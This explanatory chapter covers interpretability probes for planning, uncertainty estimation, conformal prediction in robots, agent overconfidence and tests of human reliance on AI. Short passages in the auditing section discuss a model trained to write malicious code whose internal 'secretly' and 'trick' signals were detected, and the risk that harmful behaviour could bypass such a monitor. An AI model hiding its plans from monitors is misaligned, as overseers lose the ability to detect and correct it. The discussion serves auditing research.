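In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no planner and no built-in description of the rules.

For each square, their probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never". Other probes did the same for the agent's own steps. "Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe could be highly accurate without finding any plan. The researchers therefore used a score that gives each of the five answers equal weight. Probes that read the activations did far better than probes that read the board itself. Each had only 160 adjustable numbers, so they were unlikely to be solving the puzzles themselves.

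The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when the first attempt ran into an obstacle. The predicted routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before starting. These observations suggest that the network evaluates and improves its plans, although judging this from individual examples requires some interpretation.

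The researchers then built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's numbers for "never" to squares along the short route, and the numbers for the required direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route, over 200 puzzles of each kind.

| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe's numbers | Agent's path: random numbers | Box's path: probe's numbers | Box's path: random numbers |
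|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The third step needs a control because random numbers also sent the agent the long way in roughly three out of ten cases, and the rate varied widely from one random set to another. Without that comparison, the 56.2% in the first layer would look much more impressive. In the third layer, however, the difference from the random sets is large for both kinds of puzzle.

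*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar network contained a plan, which predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a puzzle, a habit that training had encouraged and that gave it more time to compute.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, explains part of how such a network builds its routes. Groups of activations store the direction in which a box will move from each square, and the weights between them extend a route from the box and from the target. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route form. An engineer who understands this can predict how the network will respond to a new wall.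 But it took several researchers to explain part of one network that plays a small puzzle game, and a hospital robot's network would probably be much harder to understand.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A rhyming couplet is a good test of whether it plans, because a writer who picks the rhyme first can build the rest of the line towards it. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls planning implicit when it happens in the model's activations and explicit when the model writes the plan out. The planning counts as successful only if it influences both the final word and the words that lead up to it.

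Lindsey and colleagues (2025) carried out the pioneering case study, examining Claude 3.5 Haiku using a second network trained to break its computation into more readable parts. Their evidence suggested that the model picks a likely rhyme first and then chooses the words that lead up to it. *What's the plan?* describes that study as qualitative and uses simpler methods that work on many models. In that paper, adding numbers to a model's activations could change the rhyme it produced or its answer to a question.

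Ma and Rui report a less encouraging result in *Where's the Plan?*. They tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the break between the two lines, and it worked better on larger models. But when the researchers patched the activations there, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

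The other models probably had the information simply because the first line had already set the sound of the rhyme. If that line ends in "night", a probe can predict the sound whether or not the model has chosen a word. A model that has not chosen one could look back at "night" when it needs the rhyme. The two papers do not necessarily contradict each other, since adding numbers can push a model towards a rhyme at a point where it would not normally plan one.

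### Words that a model is ready to say

Probes can only find what somebody thought to look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool in July 2026 that needs no such guess. The Jacobian lens estimates which words a model's current activations would tend to make it say, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate an average over 1,000 texts:

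J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activations at that layer, and h_final is the last layer's activations at the same or a later position. J measures how much a small change in h typically changes what the model is about to write. Multiplying new activations by J and converting the result into a score for each word gives a ranked list of words that a person can read.

In one test, Anthropic's Claude model received the line "The soldier marched into the night," and completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" before the model had written the second line. When the researchers replaced the activations for "fight" with those for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, as we would expect if the model had planned ahead.

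The researchers also tested 50 questions with an unspoken middle step. For example, to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, a model has to identify the spider first. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's activations changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across all the questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the swaps work because the activations for "ant" already contain some trace of "6".

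Other experiments showed that a model can use information to guide its writing without that information showing up in the lens, or without relying on the part that does. After reading a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", it named Victor Hugo. With the same swap, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke its lines at about the right width although no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared only when it had to report the line length or use it to answer a question.

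### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Finding something inside a network is of limited use if nobody can understand it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether top chess players could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess.

AlphaZero combines a network with a search, so the researchers could compare the line of play it chose with lines it rejected. They looked for a list of numbers v that satisfied

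v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the network's activations along the chosen line, z⁻ for those along a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Among the lists that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most of its numbers at zero. Each list represented a possible concept behind AlphaZero's choice.

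The researchers tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, using positions that illustrated the concept. They eliminated the 97.6% that were not useful for teaching. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts were not distinctive enough compared with human games.

Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Three players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16.

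| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 |

In one puzzle, the obvious move was to put a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, so that Black would drive it away with a pawn and weaken the position around the king. The grandmaster had chosen the obvious move but recognised the purpose of the detour after seeing AlphaZero's calculations. This player had found none of the moves in the first four puzzles, but found two of four in new puzzles about the same concept.

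All four players improved, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group studied unrelated positions. The researchers did make that comparison when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from positions chosen for the concept than from random ones. One grandmaster also solved a puzzle before the lesson but failed one on the same concept afterwards.

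The players learned from examples and lines of play, as chess players normally do, so they never had to interpret the network's activations. This approach may suit other systems too. An engineer who finds an unfamiliar concept in a robot's network could show technicians ten situations where it is strong and ten where it is weak, then test whether they can predict the robot's behaviour in new ones. But the chess study required some of the best players in the world and a lot of their time, so it is little evidence of whether a busy nurse could learn such a concept.

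### What owners and auditors can use today

These methods barely help ordinary users in the middle of a task. A nurse has no time to study activations, and customers of a commercial language model usually cannot access them. A robot with a learned policy stores no route, but its manufacturer could use a probe to predict its turns and operate a turn signal. But if the probe mispredicted one turn in twenty, visitors might be safer without the signal.

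Developers can use probes and interventions to test a suspicion raised by a saliency map or an odd remark in a reasoning trace. The Jacobian lens takes little compute to run once someone has calculated J, so a company could use it to pick out conversations for human review. Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. An outside auditor could do the same work, but only with access to the network and permission to change its activations. A buyer should put both in the contract.

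Showing that a network has no plan is much harder than showing that it has one. A negative result covers only the concepts, layers and situations that researchers tested, and a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. Jenner and colleagues succeeded partly because they guessed correctly that Leela stores a future move on the square where the piece will land. The Jacobian lens needs no such guess, but it works less well for concepts that no single token names. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in it, and they warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the part of the network the lens can read.

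Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 systems contain a harmful plan, and an audit finds 60% of these plans with no false alarms. It will miss the other 40, so about 4% of the 940 systems that pass will still contain a harmful plan, compared with 10% before the audit. That is a real improvement, but nobody knows the true detection rate for a commercial agent. Auditors could estimate it by training networks with known hidden plans and seeing how many a separate team finds, although planted plans may be easier to detect than ones that developed during ordinary training.

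An audit report should therefore state which plans the auditors looked for, where they looked, and how often their methods found planted ones. The hospital should also keep protections such as a speed limit and a locked door to the operating theatre, which work whether or not the robot is planning something.

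## Telling users when the system is likely to be wrong

Audits miss some faults, and people approve plans that later fail, so users also need a warning when a mistake is likely. "Confidence: 70%" is a poor warning because it doesn't tell them what to do. The right response depends on what the system is unsure about. A robot that can't tell whether a door is open should look again, but if it can't tell which of two samples a nurse meant, it should ask her.

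### Four kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a nurse tells a delivery robot to take "the sample" to the laboratory. The robot may be uncertain about four things:

- The present state. The camera image gives a 70% probability that the door ahead is open. The robot can move closer and take another picture.
- The effects of an action. The door is open, but the corridor behind it takes anywhere from one to four minutes, depending on the crowd. Another picture of the door won't narrow this range, so the planner has to allow for it.
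- What the user wants. The drawer holds two samples, and only the nurse knows which one she meant.
- Whether the situation resembles the training data. Builders have hung plastic sheeting across the corridor, and no training picture contained anything like it. The door network still produces a probability, but its past accuracy says little about this case. The robot should stop and call a technician.

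A single confidence score combines different sources of uncertainty, which call for different responses. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point about language-model agents in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask a clarifying question. If the agent lacks knowledge, it should search for it or hand the task over. If a tool is unreliable, the agent should query it again or use another source.

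Some systems estimate how clear an instruction is separately from how likely the task is to succeed, as the planner in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) does. A robot with both estimates could ask a nurse to clarify an unclear instruction, and call a technician when the instruction is clear but the task is unlikely to succeed.

### Noticing an unfamiliar situation

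Uncertainty about inputs unlike the training data is the hardest kind to detect, because a network can still give a confident answer to them. One common test is to train several copies of the network from different random starting weights and check whether their answers match.

Suppose four copies of the door network give an average probability of 50% that a door is open. If each copy gives 50%, the picture is probably ambiguous, perhaps because the door is half hidden. If two give 98% and two give 2%, the copies have learned rules that agree on the training pictures but not on this one, which suggests the picture is unfamiliar.

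This test is harder to apply to a language model because a deployed model is a single trained network, as Lin and colleagues point out. Researchers use substitutes, such as several small add-ons trained separately for the same model. Because the copies learned from the same data, they can also agree on a wrong answer.

Another test measures how far the network's activations for a new picture are from those for the training pictures. An engineer might set the alarm to go off when this distance is greater than it is for 99% of ordinary pictures. A robot that processes 2,000 ordinary pictures a day will then raise 20 false alarms a day, and a technician who gets that many may soon ignore real alarms too.

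### Checking calibration

A system's stated confidence is calibrated if the system is right in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence, in 60% of the cases where it states 60%, and so on. To check this, a tester collects predictions with known outcomes, groups them by stated confidence, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of predictions that were correct. The developers must not have used these cases for training or tuning.

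Suppose a robot states its confidence that each of 200 deliveries will arrive on time.

| Stated confidence | Deliveries | Average stated | Actually on time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 40 | 60% | 24 (60%) | 0 points |
| 70–89% | 60 | 80% | 42 (70%) | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 80 (80%) | 15 points |

The robot is overconfident at the top of the scale, where the nurse is most likely to rely on it. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group: (40 × 0 + 60 × 10 + 100 × 15) / 200 = 10.5 points. The manufacturer could correct the display to show 80% whenever the robot computes about 95%, then test the correction on new deliveries.

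Results from small groups of predictions can be misleading. If a robot correctly gives each sample a 95% chance of arriving on time, it will still deliver eight or fewer of ten on time in about 9% of such tests. Lin and colleagues note that changing the number of groups can also change which method looks best. Averages can hide large errors too. Suppose a robot always states 90%, but is right 98% of the time on one floor and 82% on another. If it makes equal numbers of trips to both, it will look perfectly calibrated.

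Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. In the table, 146 of the 200 deliveries were on time, so a robot that stated 73% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would never help the nurse decide which sample to fetch. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

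### From one step to a whole task

Even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the probability that all 30 steps of a task succeed is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. This assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, and both assumptions often fail.

If each step of a robot's 30-step trip succeeds 98% of the time, the whole trip could succeed anywhere from 40% to 98% of the time, depending on how the errors are spread across trips. The rate is 98% if the errors all share a cause, such as a map that is out of date on 2% of trips and makes every step fail on those trips. It is 40% if no trip has more than one failed step, because each of the 30 steps then causes a different 2% of trips to fail, or 60% in total.

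If the robot notices and corrects half of its errors, its success rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, and it completes all 30 steps about 74% of the time. An agent that can repeat a failed search may likewise do much better than the simple calculation suggests, but some errors can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong patient.

Developers should compare a system's confidence that it will complete the whole task with whether it does, and should do this separately at different points during the task. When Lin and colleagues did this for four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, combining all the points hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task. The models' stated confidence also did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

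### A robot that asks for help

A robot can use its confidence to decide when to ask a question, even if that confidence is poorly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of options containing the right one at a chosen rate. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gets the five options as a multiple-choice question, and the probability it assigns to each option's letter is used as its confidence in that option.

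The program also needs calibration cases, which are earlier situations in which a person has marked the right option. Suppose a hospital has 19 of these and accepts a 10% error rate:

1. For each case, subtract the model's confidence in the right option from 1. A high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. When this is not a whole number, round it up.
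3. If the 18th score is 0.70, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.
4. If one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

A nurse asks the robot to take a sample "to the lab". The model gives 0.55 to the blood laboratory, 0.35 to pathology and 0.10 to the research building. Two options reach 0.30, so the robot asks her which of the two she means. If the numbers had been 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the robot would have set off for the blood laboratory.

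The method works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the 19 cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the combined order. The score therefore has an 18/20 chance of falling within the first 18 positions, in which case the set contains the right option. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but inaccurate confidence leads to more questions for the user. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was biased towards certain option letters. On kitchen tasks it still met the target of 85% correct plans, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

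The set is guaranteed to contain the right option at least 90% of the time, averaged over both the choice of calibration cases and the new requests. If a hospital calibrates once, with only 19 cases, there is about a one in twelve chance that its actual rate is below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold so that they could be 99% sure their calibration cases would give the promised rate.

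The 90% guarantee applies to all requests taken together, so the robot may be right less often on some kinds of request, or when it acts without asking. Suppose it asks the nurse about 60 of 100 requests and gets all 60 right. If all ten errors fall among the other 40, it is right only 75% of the time when it acts alone. The hospital should measure its accuracy on those requests separately, because nobody checks them.

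For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each calibration task by the lowest confidence that the right option received at any step. They calibrate on whole tasks, so the guarantee covers the whole plan without assuming that the steps are independent. The table shows the results with real robots, where the sorting task had several steps and the kitchen tasks had one.

| Test | Target | Right plan, no help | Right plan, with help | Task completed, with help | Trials with a question |
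|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 41% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Kitchen tasks | 85% | 62% | 87% | 76% | 67% |

Help made a large difference, but the robots needed it often. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in carrying out a plan, such as dropping the right bottle, so in the kitchen the plans met the target but task completion fell short. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the person answers correctly.

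### When the hospital changes

The guarantee fails when the environment changes, because new requests no longer come from the same source as the calibration cases. Suppose the hospital calibrates in March and opens a second blood laboratory in June. If the right laboratory now gets a confidence below 0.30 in four requests out of ten, the set contains it only 60% of the time. The program will keep using the old threshold, and nothing on the robot's screen will show that the 90% no longer applies.

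The hospital can collect new cases after every major change. It can also use a robust version of the method, which enlarges the sets so that the guarantee still holds after changes up to a certain size. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies robust conformal prediction to planning. Someone still has to decide beforehand how large a change to allow for, and larger sets lead to more questions.

Much of the work since 2023 has tried to reduce how often the system asks for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model further to make the sets of options smaller, and reports that its robots needed help less often than those using other methods. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a model to account for possibilities that affect what the user wants, such as whether she is left- or right-handed, and combines the model's confidence across them. This also made requests for help less frequent,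 while the sets still contained the right option at a high rate.

Conformal prediction can also help detect unfamiliar requests, because sometimes no option reaches the threshold and the set is empty. *DROM* (2026) uses this in a robot arm with a fixed list of skills. Its test included 50 requests that needed several skills in sequence. Most produced an empty set, and the system passed them to a language model to divide into steps. But it treated 20% of the 50 as confident matches for a single skill, so a set with one option doesn't prove that the request is familiar.

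### When a check is worth its cost

Somebody has to decide how much confidence is enough to go ahead without a check. Let p be the probability of an error, L the cost of the error and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. If the check always catches the error, and fixing it at that point costs nothing, the loss with a check is just c. So a check is worthwhile when

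p × L > c, or p > c / L

Suppose a secretary is about to approve a non-refundable £500 booking, and checking it would take £2 worth of her time. She should check it if the agent is wrong on more than 2/500, or 0.4%, of bookings like this one. If the airline lets her correct mistakes for £30, the threshold rises to 2/30, or about 6.7%.

Few checks catch every error. If hers catches only half, it saves p × 0.5 × £500, so the threshold doubles to 0.8%. A weak check can therefore waste time even when errors are fairly common. For irreversible harm, such as from giving a patient the wrong drug, it may be impossible to agree on a value for L, and a hospital would do better to require a check every time.

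The rule also fails if p comes from an overconfident agent. Suppose an agent reports 99.8% confidence in a booking. The expected loss is then £1 and a check costs £2, so under the rule the booking isn't worth checking. But if 3% of bookings with that reported confidence are wrong, the expected loss is really £15.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered language models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but poor because those estimates were too high. After several failures, some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models, declined more contracts and earned more, but all of them remained overconfident.

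### Whether agents can predict their own success

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that agents are overconfident, but differ on how well the agents' confidence separates successes from failures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code.

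| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Estimates made before any code was written separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after reading the code. The differences could be due to chance, but they were in the same direction for all three models. This may be because plausible code distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one case, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because of a detail it could not look up, then raised its estimate to 82% after reading a tidy solution that turned out to fail.

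Asking another model for a second opinion may add little. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction (success or failure) on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Asking the reviewer to find bugs helped more. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at a little over twice the cost per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, asking for bugs only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. Correcting its original estimates with a simple formula reduced the error to 0.01, but such a correction can't improve their ranking, so they would still barely separate good code from bad.

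*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on web research and expert exam questions and found final estimates much more informative. The confidence that agents stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. The two studies' results may differ because of the tasks, since a research agent often finishes by finding a page that confirms its answer, while code can look right and still fail a hidden test.

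Halfway through the work, however, none of the measures Li and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.60. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so their confidence at that point may be about a line they will soon drop. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch. Li and colleagues got better results by using the final confidence to decide whether to start again than by interrupting the agent midway.

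Confidence during programming tasks was no more reliable. Kaddour and colleagues found that it usually fell as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude worked, but by similar amounts whether they went on to succeed or fail. In Barkan and colleagues' tests, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Users therefore learn little from watching the number rise or fall during a task.

Small models that run on a user's own computer need more caution. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, while two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and a small model both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and the small model in none. A confidence threshold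 chosen for one model may therefore be useless for another.

Training can bring an agent's stated confidence closer to its actual success rate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent in a simulated household with 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 70%, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 1.0 earns 0.70. Training with rewards of this kind cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate.

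The trained agent mainly learned which tasks were too hard for it. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which users need to know when deciding whether to stop the agent. Improvements may also fail to carry over to new kinds of work. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), changes to the software around GPT-5.5 improved its estimates of which tasks in the same family were feasible, but the improvement on independent tasks could have been due to chance.

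A buyer can run a similar test without access to the model's internals. She could have the agent predict its success on 100 past bookings, let it attempt them in a test environment, and group the results as in the delivery table. She should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### Putting uncertainty on the screen

A well-calibrated number helps only if people know what to do with it. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a design guide from the company's research group on people and AI, describes four ways to show confidence:

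- Categories such as high, medium and low are quick to read. The designer has to choose the boundaries and tell the user what to do in each category.
- A list of the most likely alternatives suits cases of low confidence, because it prompts people to use their own judgment. KnowNo's questions are lists of this kind.
- A percentage is precise, but people may not know whether 80% is good or bad for the task. Few would act differently at 85.8% and 87%.
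- A graphic can show a range of outcomes, although some kinds are clear only to experts.

The guide also advises against showing the system's confidence level if it doesn't affect the user's decision or is likely to mislead. This is design advice, so it doesn't establish which display works best. Graphics have some experimental support. Google PAIR cites a 2018 study by Fernandes and colleagues in which graphs of uncertain arrival times improved people's decisions about public transport. A nurse waiting for a robot faces a similar decision, but the result may not apply to an agent's confidence that its code is correct.

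Words are easier to read than numbers but less exact. One nurse may take "probably on time" to mean 60% and another 90%, and a technician can't check the phrase against the robot's record. A count such as "8 of the last 10 trips like this arrived by 14:20" avoids both problems if the trips were similar.

An answer's tone also affects how much people trust it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reviews research in which fluent, confident answers seemed more trustworthy whether or not they were accurate. A small "confidence: 60%" label under a confident paragraph may therefore have little effect, so designers should make the wording match the number.

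Ryser and colleagues also surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false answers from language models. Among those who used such models, 49% said that these errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some adjusted their trust to the stakes, including one who trusted the answers completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70–80% when the answers had to be right. These are self-reports, and people may act differently when they see a warning on the screen.

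Warnings are most useful when they identify the source of the uncertainty. In Google PAIR's example, a running app that recommends a route after 6 pm warns the runner that its recommendations don't include data about street lights. She can then check the lighting before she leaves, whereas "Be careful on your evening run" would give her nothing specific to act on.

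## Testing whether people rely on the system correctly

An explanation's usefulness depends on what people do with it. Developers often test an explanation by asking users whether they liked it or whether they trust the system, but the answers are a poor guide to whether people accept the system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

### Why ratings mislead

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people answer questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. Of those who saw human-written explanations that also argued for a second answer when the AI was unsure, 63% called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they got right.

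People can give higher ratings to a design that leads them to over-rely on an AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of presenting an AI's advice, and people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who reported more trust in the AI tended to do worse on the questions it got wrong.

### Trust that fits the system

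Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a widely used account of trust in machines, focuses on whether people's trust in a system is appropriate rather than how much they trust it. It describes calibration and two other properties that appropriate trust needs.

Resolution is how closely a person's trust follows differences in what the system can do. If a renovation cuts a robot's success rate from 99% to 70% and a nurse trusts it almost as much as before, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is whether a person's trust varies between parts of the system and over time. A technician may trust a robot's route planner but not its door classifier, and trust both less during visiting hours.

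Lee and See also note that people can base their trust on the system's performance, the process by which it works, or the purpose its designers had in mind. Most explanations are about process. A nurse who has seen the robot's delivery record has evidence about performance, and may not need an explanation to decide whether to wait.

A high average level of trust is therefore the wrong target. A test has to include situations in which the system does well and others in which it does badly, and check whether people treat the two differently. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* applies the same standard to behaviour, judging people's reliance by whether it changes with the quality of the advice.

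### The explanation paradox

Dietterich said that buyers demanded explanation facilities in expert systems but nobody used them, which he called the "explanation paradox". He gave no source, so this is an expert's recollection rather than a measured result.

He also observed that people are surprisingly willing to trust a system after a little experience with it. He wondered whether they assume it works from broad principles when it may only have memorised thousands of cases. A short run of successes is weak evidence for either explanation. If a robot succeeds on 80% of its trips, about a third of new users will see no failures in their first five trips (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and they may stop looking at its explanations before it first fails.

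A less worrying interpretation is that the buyer and the user want different things. A hospital manager may want explanations in case of a rare accident, and a feature that an investigator opens once a year can still be worth having. But the paradox means that demand for explanations is no evidence that they improve anyone's decisions.

Dietterich lists possible measures of explanation quality and puts two question marks after "user satisfaction". The other measures are whether people can act appropriately on the explanation, know when to trust the system and when not to, and predict its actions and when it will ask for help.

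### Running the test

Suppose a hospital robot proposes either the lift or the ramp for each trip, and a technician can accept the proposal or reverse it. The hospital wants to know whether explanations improve her decisions. It could test this as follows:

1. Collect past trips for which the better choice is known, including some where the robot chose wrongly. The mistakes should be ones the robot really makes.
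2. Divide the technicians into three groups at random. One group decides without the robot's proposal, one sees the proposal, and one sees the proposal with an explanation. If the finished product will display confidence, both groups that see proposals should see it too.
3. Record whether each technician accepts or reverses each proposal, and how long she takes.
4. Calculate over-reliance as a share of the wrong proposals and, separately, under-reliance as a share of the right ones.
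5. Compare the joint score, which is the number of correct final decisions, with the scores of the technicians alone, the robot alone, and the group without explanations.
6. On a separate set of trips, ask technicians to predict what the robot will propose. These trips should be separate because a person who has just made a prediction may stick to it when she decides.

Suppose there are 100 trips and the robot is right on 80 of them. The results might look like this:

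| | Proposal only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted (of 80) | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 20) | 15 | 18 |
| All proposals accepted | 91 | 96 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 2.5% |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 90% |
| Wrong proposals corrected | 5 | 2 |
| Joint score | 76 + 5 = 81 | 78 + 2 = 80 |

The calculation assumes that technicians who reject a wrong proposal always choose the right answer instead, and that those who reject a right proposal always choose a wrong one. This is always true when there are only two options. With more options, a person can replace one wrong answer with another, so the joint score may be lower than calculated.

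With explanations, acceptance rose from 91 to 96, which a manufacturer could present as a gain in trust, but the joint score fell from 81 to 80. The robot scored 80 on its own, so the technicians improved on it slightly when they had no explanations and added nothing when they did. In the second case, the hospital could have saved their time by letting the robot decide. Comparing the robot with explanations only to technicians working alone would have hidden this. If the technicians get 70 trips right by themselves, the robot with explanations raises their score to 80, but the robot without explanations raises it to 81.

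The joint score also counts all mistakes equally. If accepting a wrong proposal wastes 30 minutes and reversing a right one wastes 5, the group without explanations loses 15 × 30 + 4 × 5 = 470 minutes and the group with them loses 550. If the two times are swapped, the losses are 195 and 150 minutes, so the hospital should keep the explanations.

Twenty judgments of wrong proposals are too few for a real test. The hospital needs roughly 100 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 90% over-reliance, and more if each technician contributes many of them. It can save time by using wrong proposals in half of the test cases and then weighting the results to match normal use. At 80% accuracy, the expected score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 25 = 81, as before. But people who see the robot fail half the time may be more suspicious than they would be at work, so some of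 the testing should use the normal error rate.

For numerical advice, such as an arrival time, researchers often measure the weight of advice:

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the system's, and u₂ is the person's final one. If she first estimates 10 minutes, the robot estimates 20 and she settles on 15, the weight is 0.5. The first estimate lets testers distinguish people who changed their minds from those who already agreed with the system. A high weight is a good sign only when the advice was better than the first estimate. Asking for a first estimate can also change how people use the advice, so the result may not apply to a product that doesn't ask for one.

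### Predicting a system and catching its mistakes

People who can predict a system may still fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated flat prices with a model's help. The model added up contributions from either two facts about each flat (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw the formula, and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same flats and, for almost all of them, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

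The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary flats they followed these predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model without its formula, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate. They did report slightly more confidence in their model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

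The test also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the model's price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

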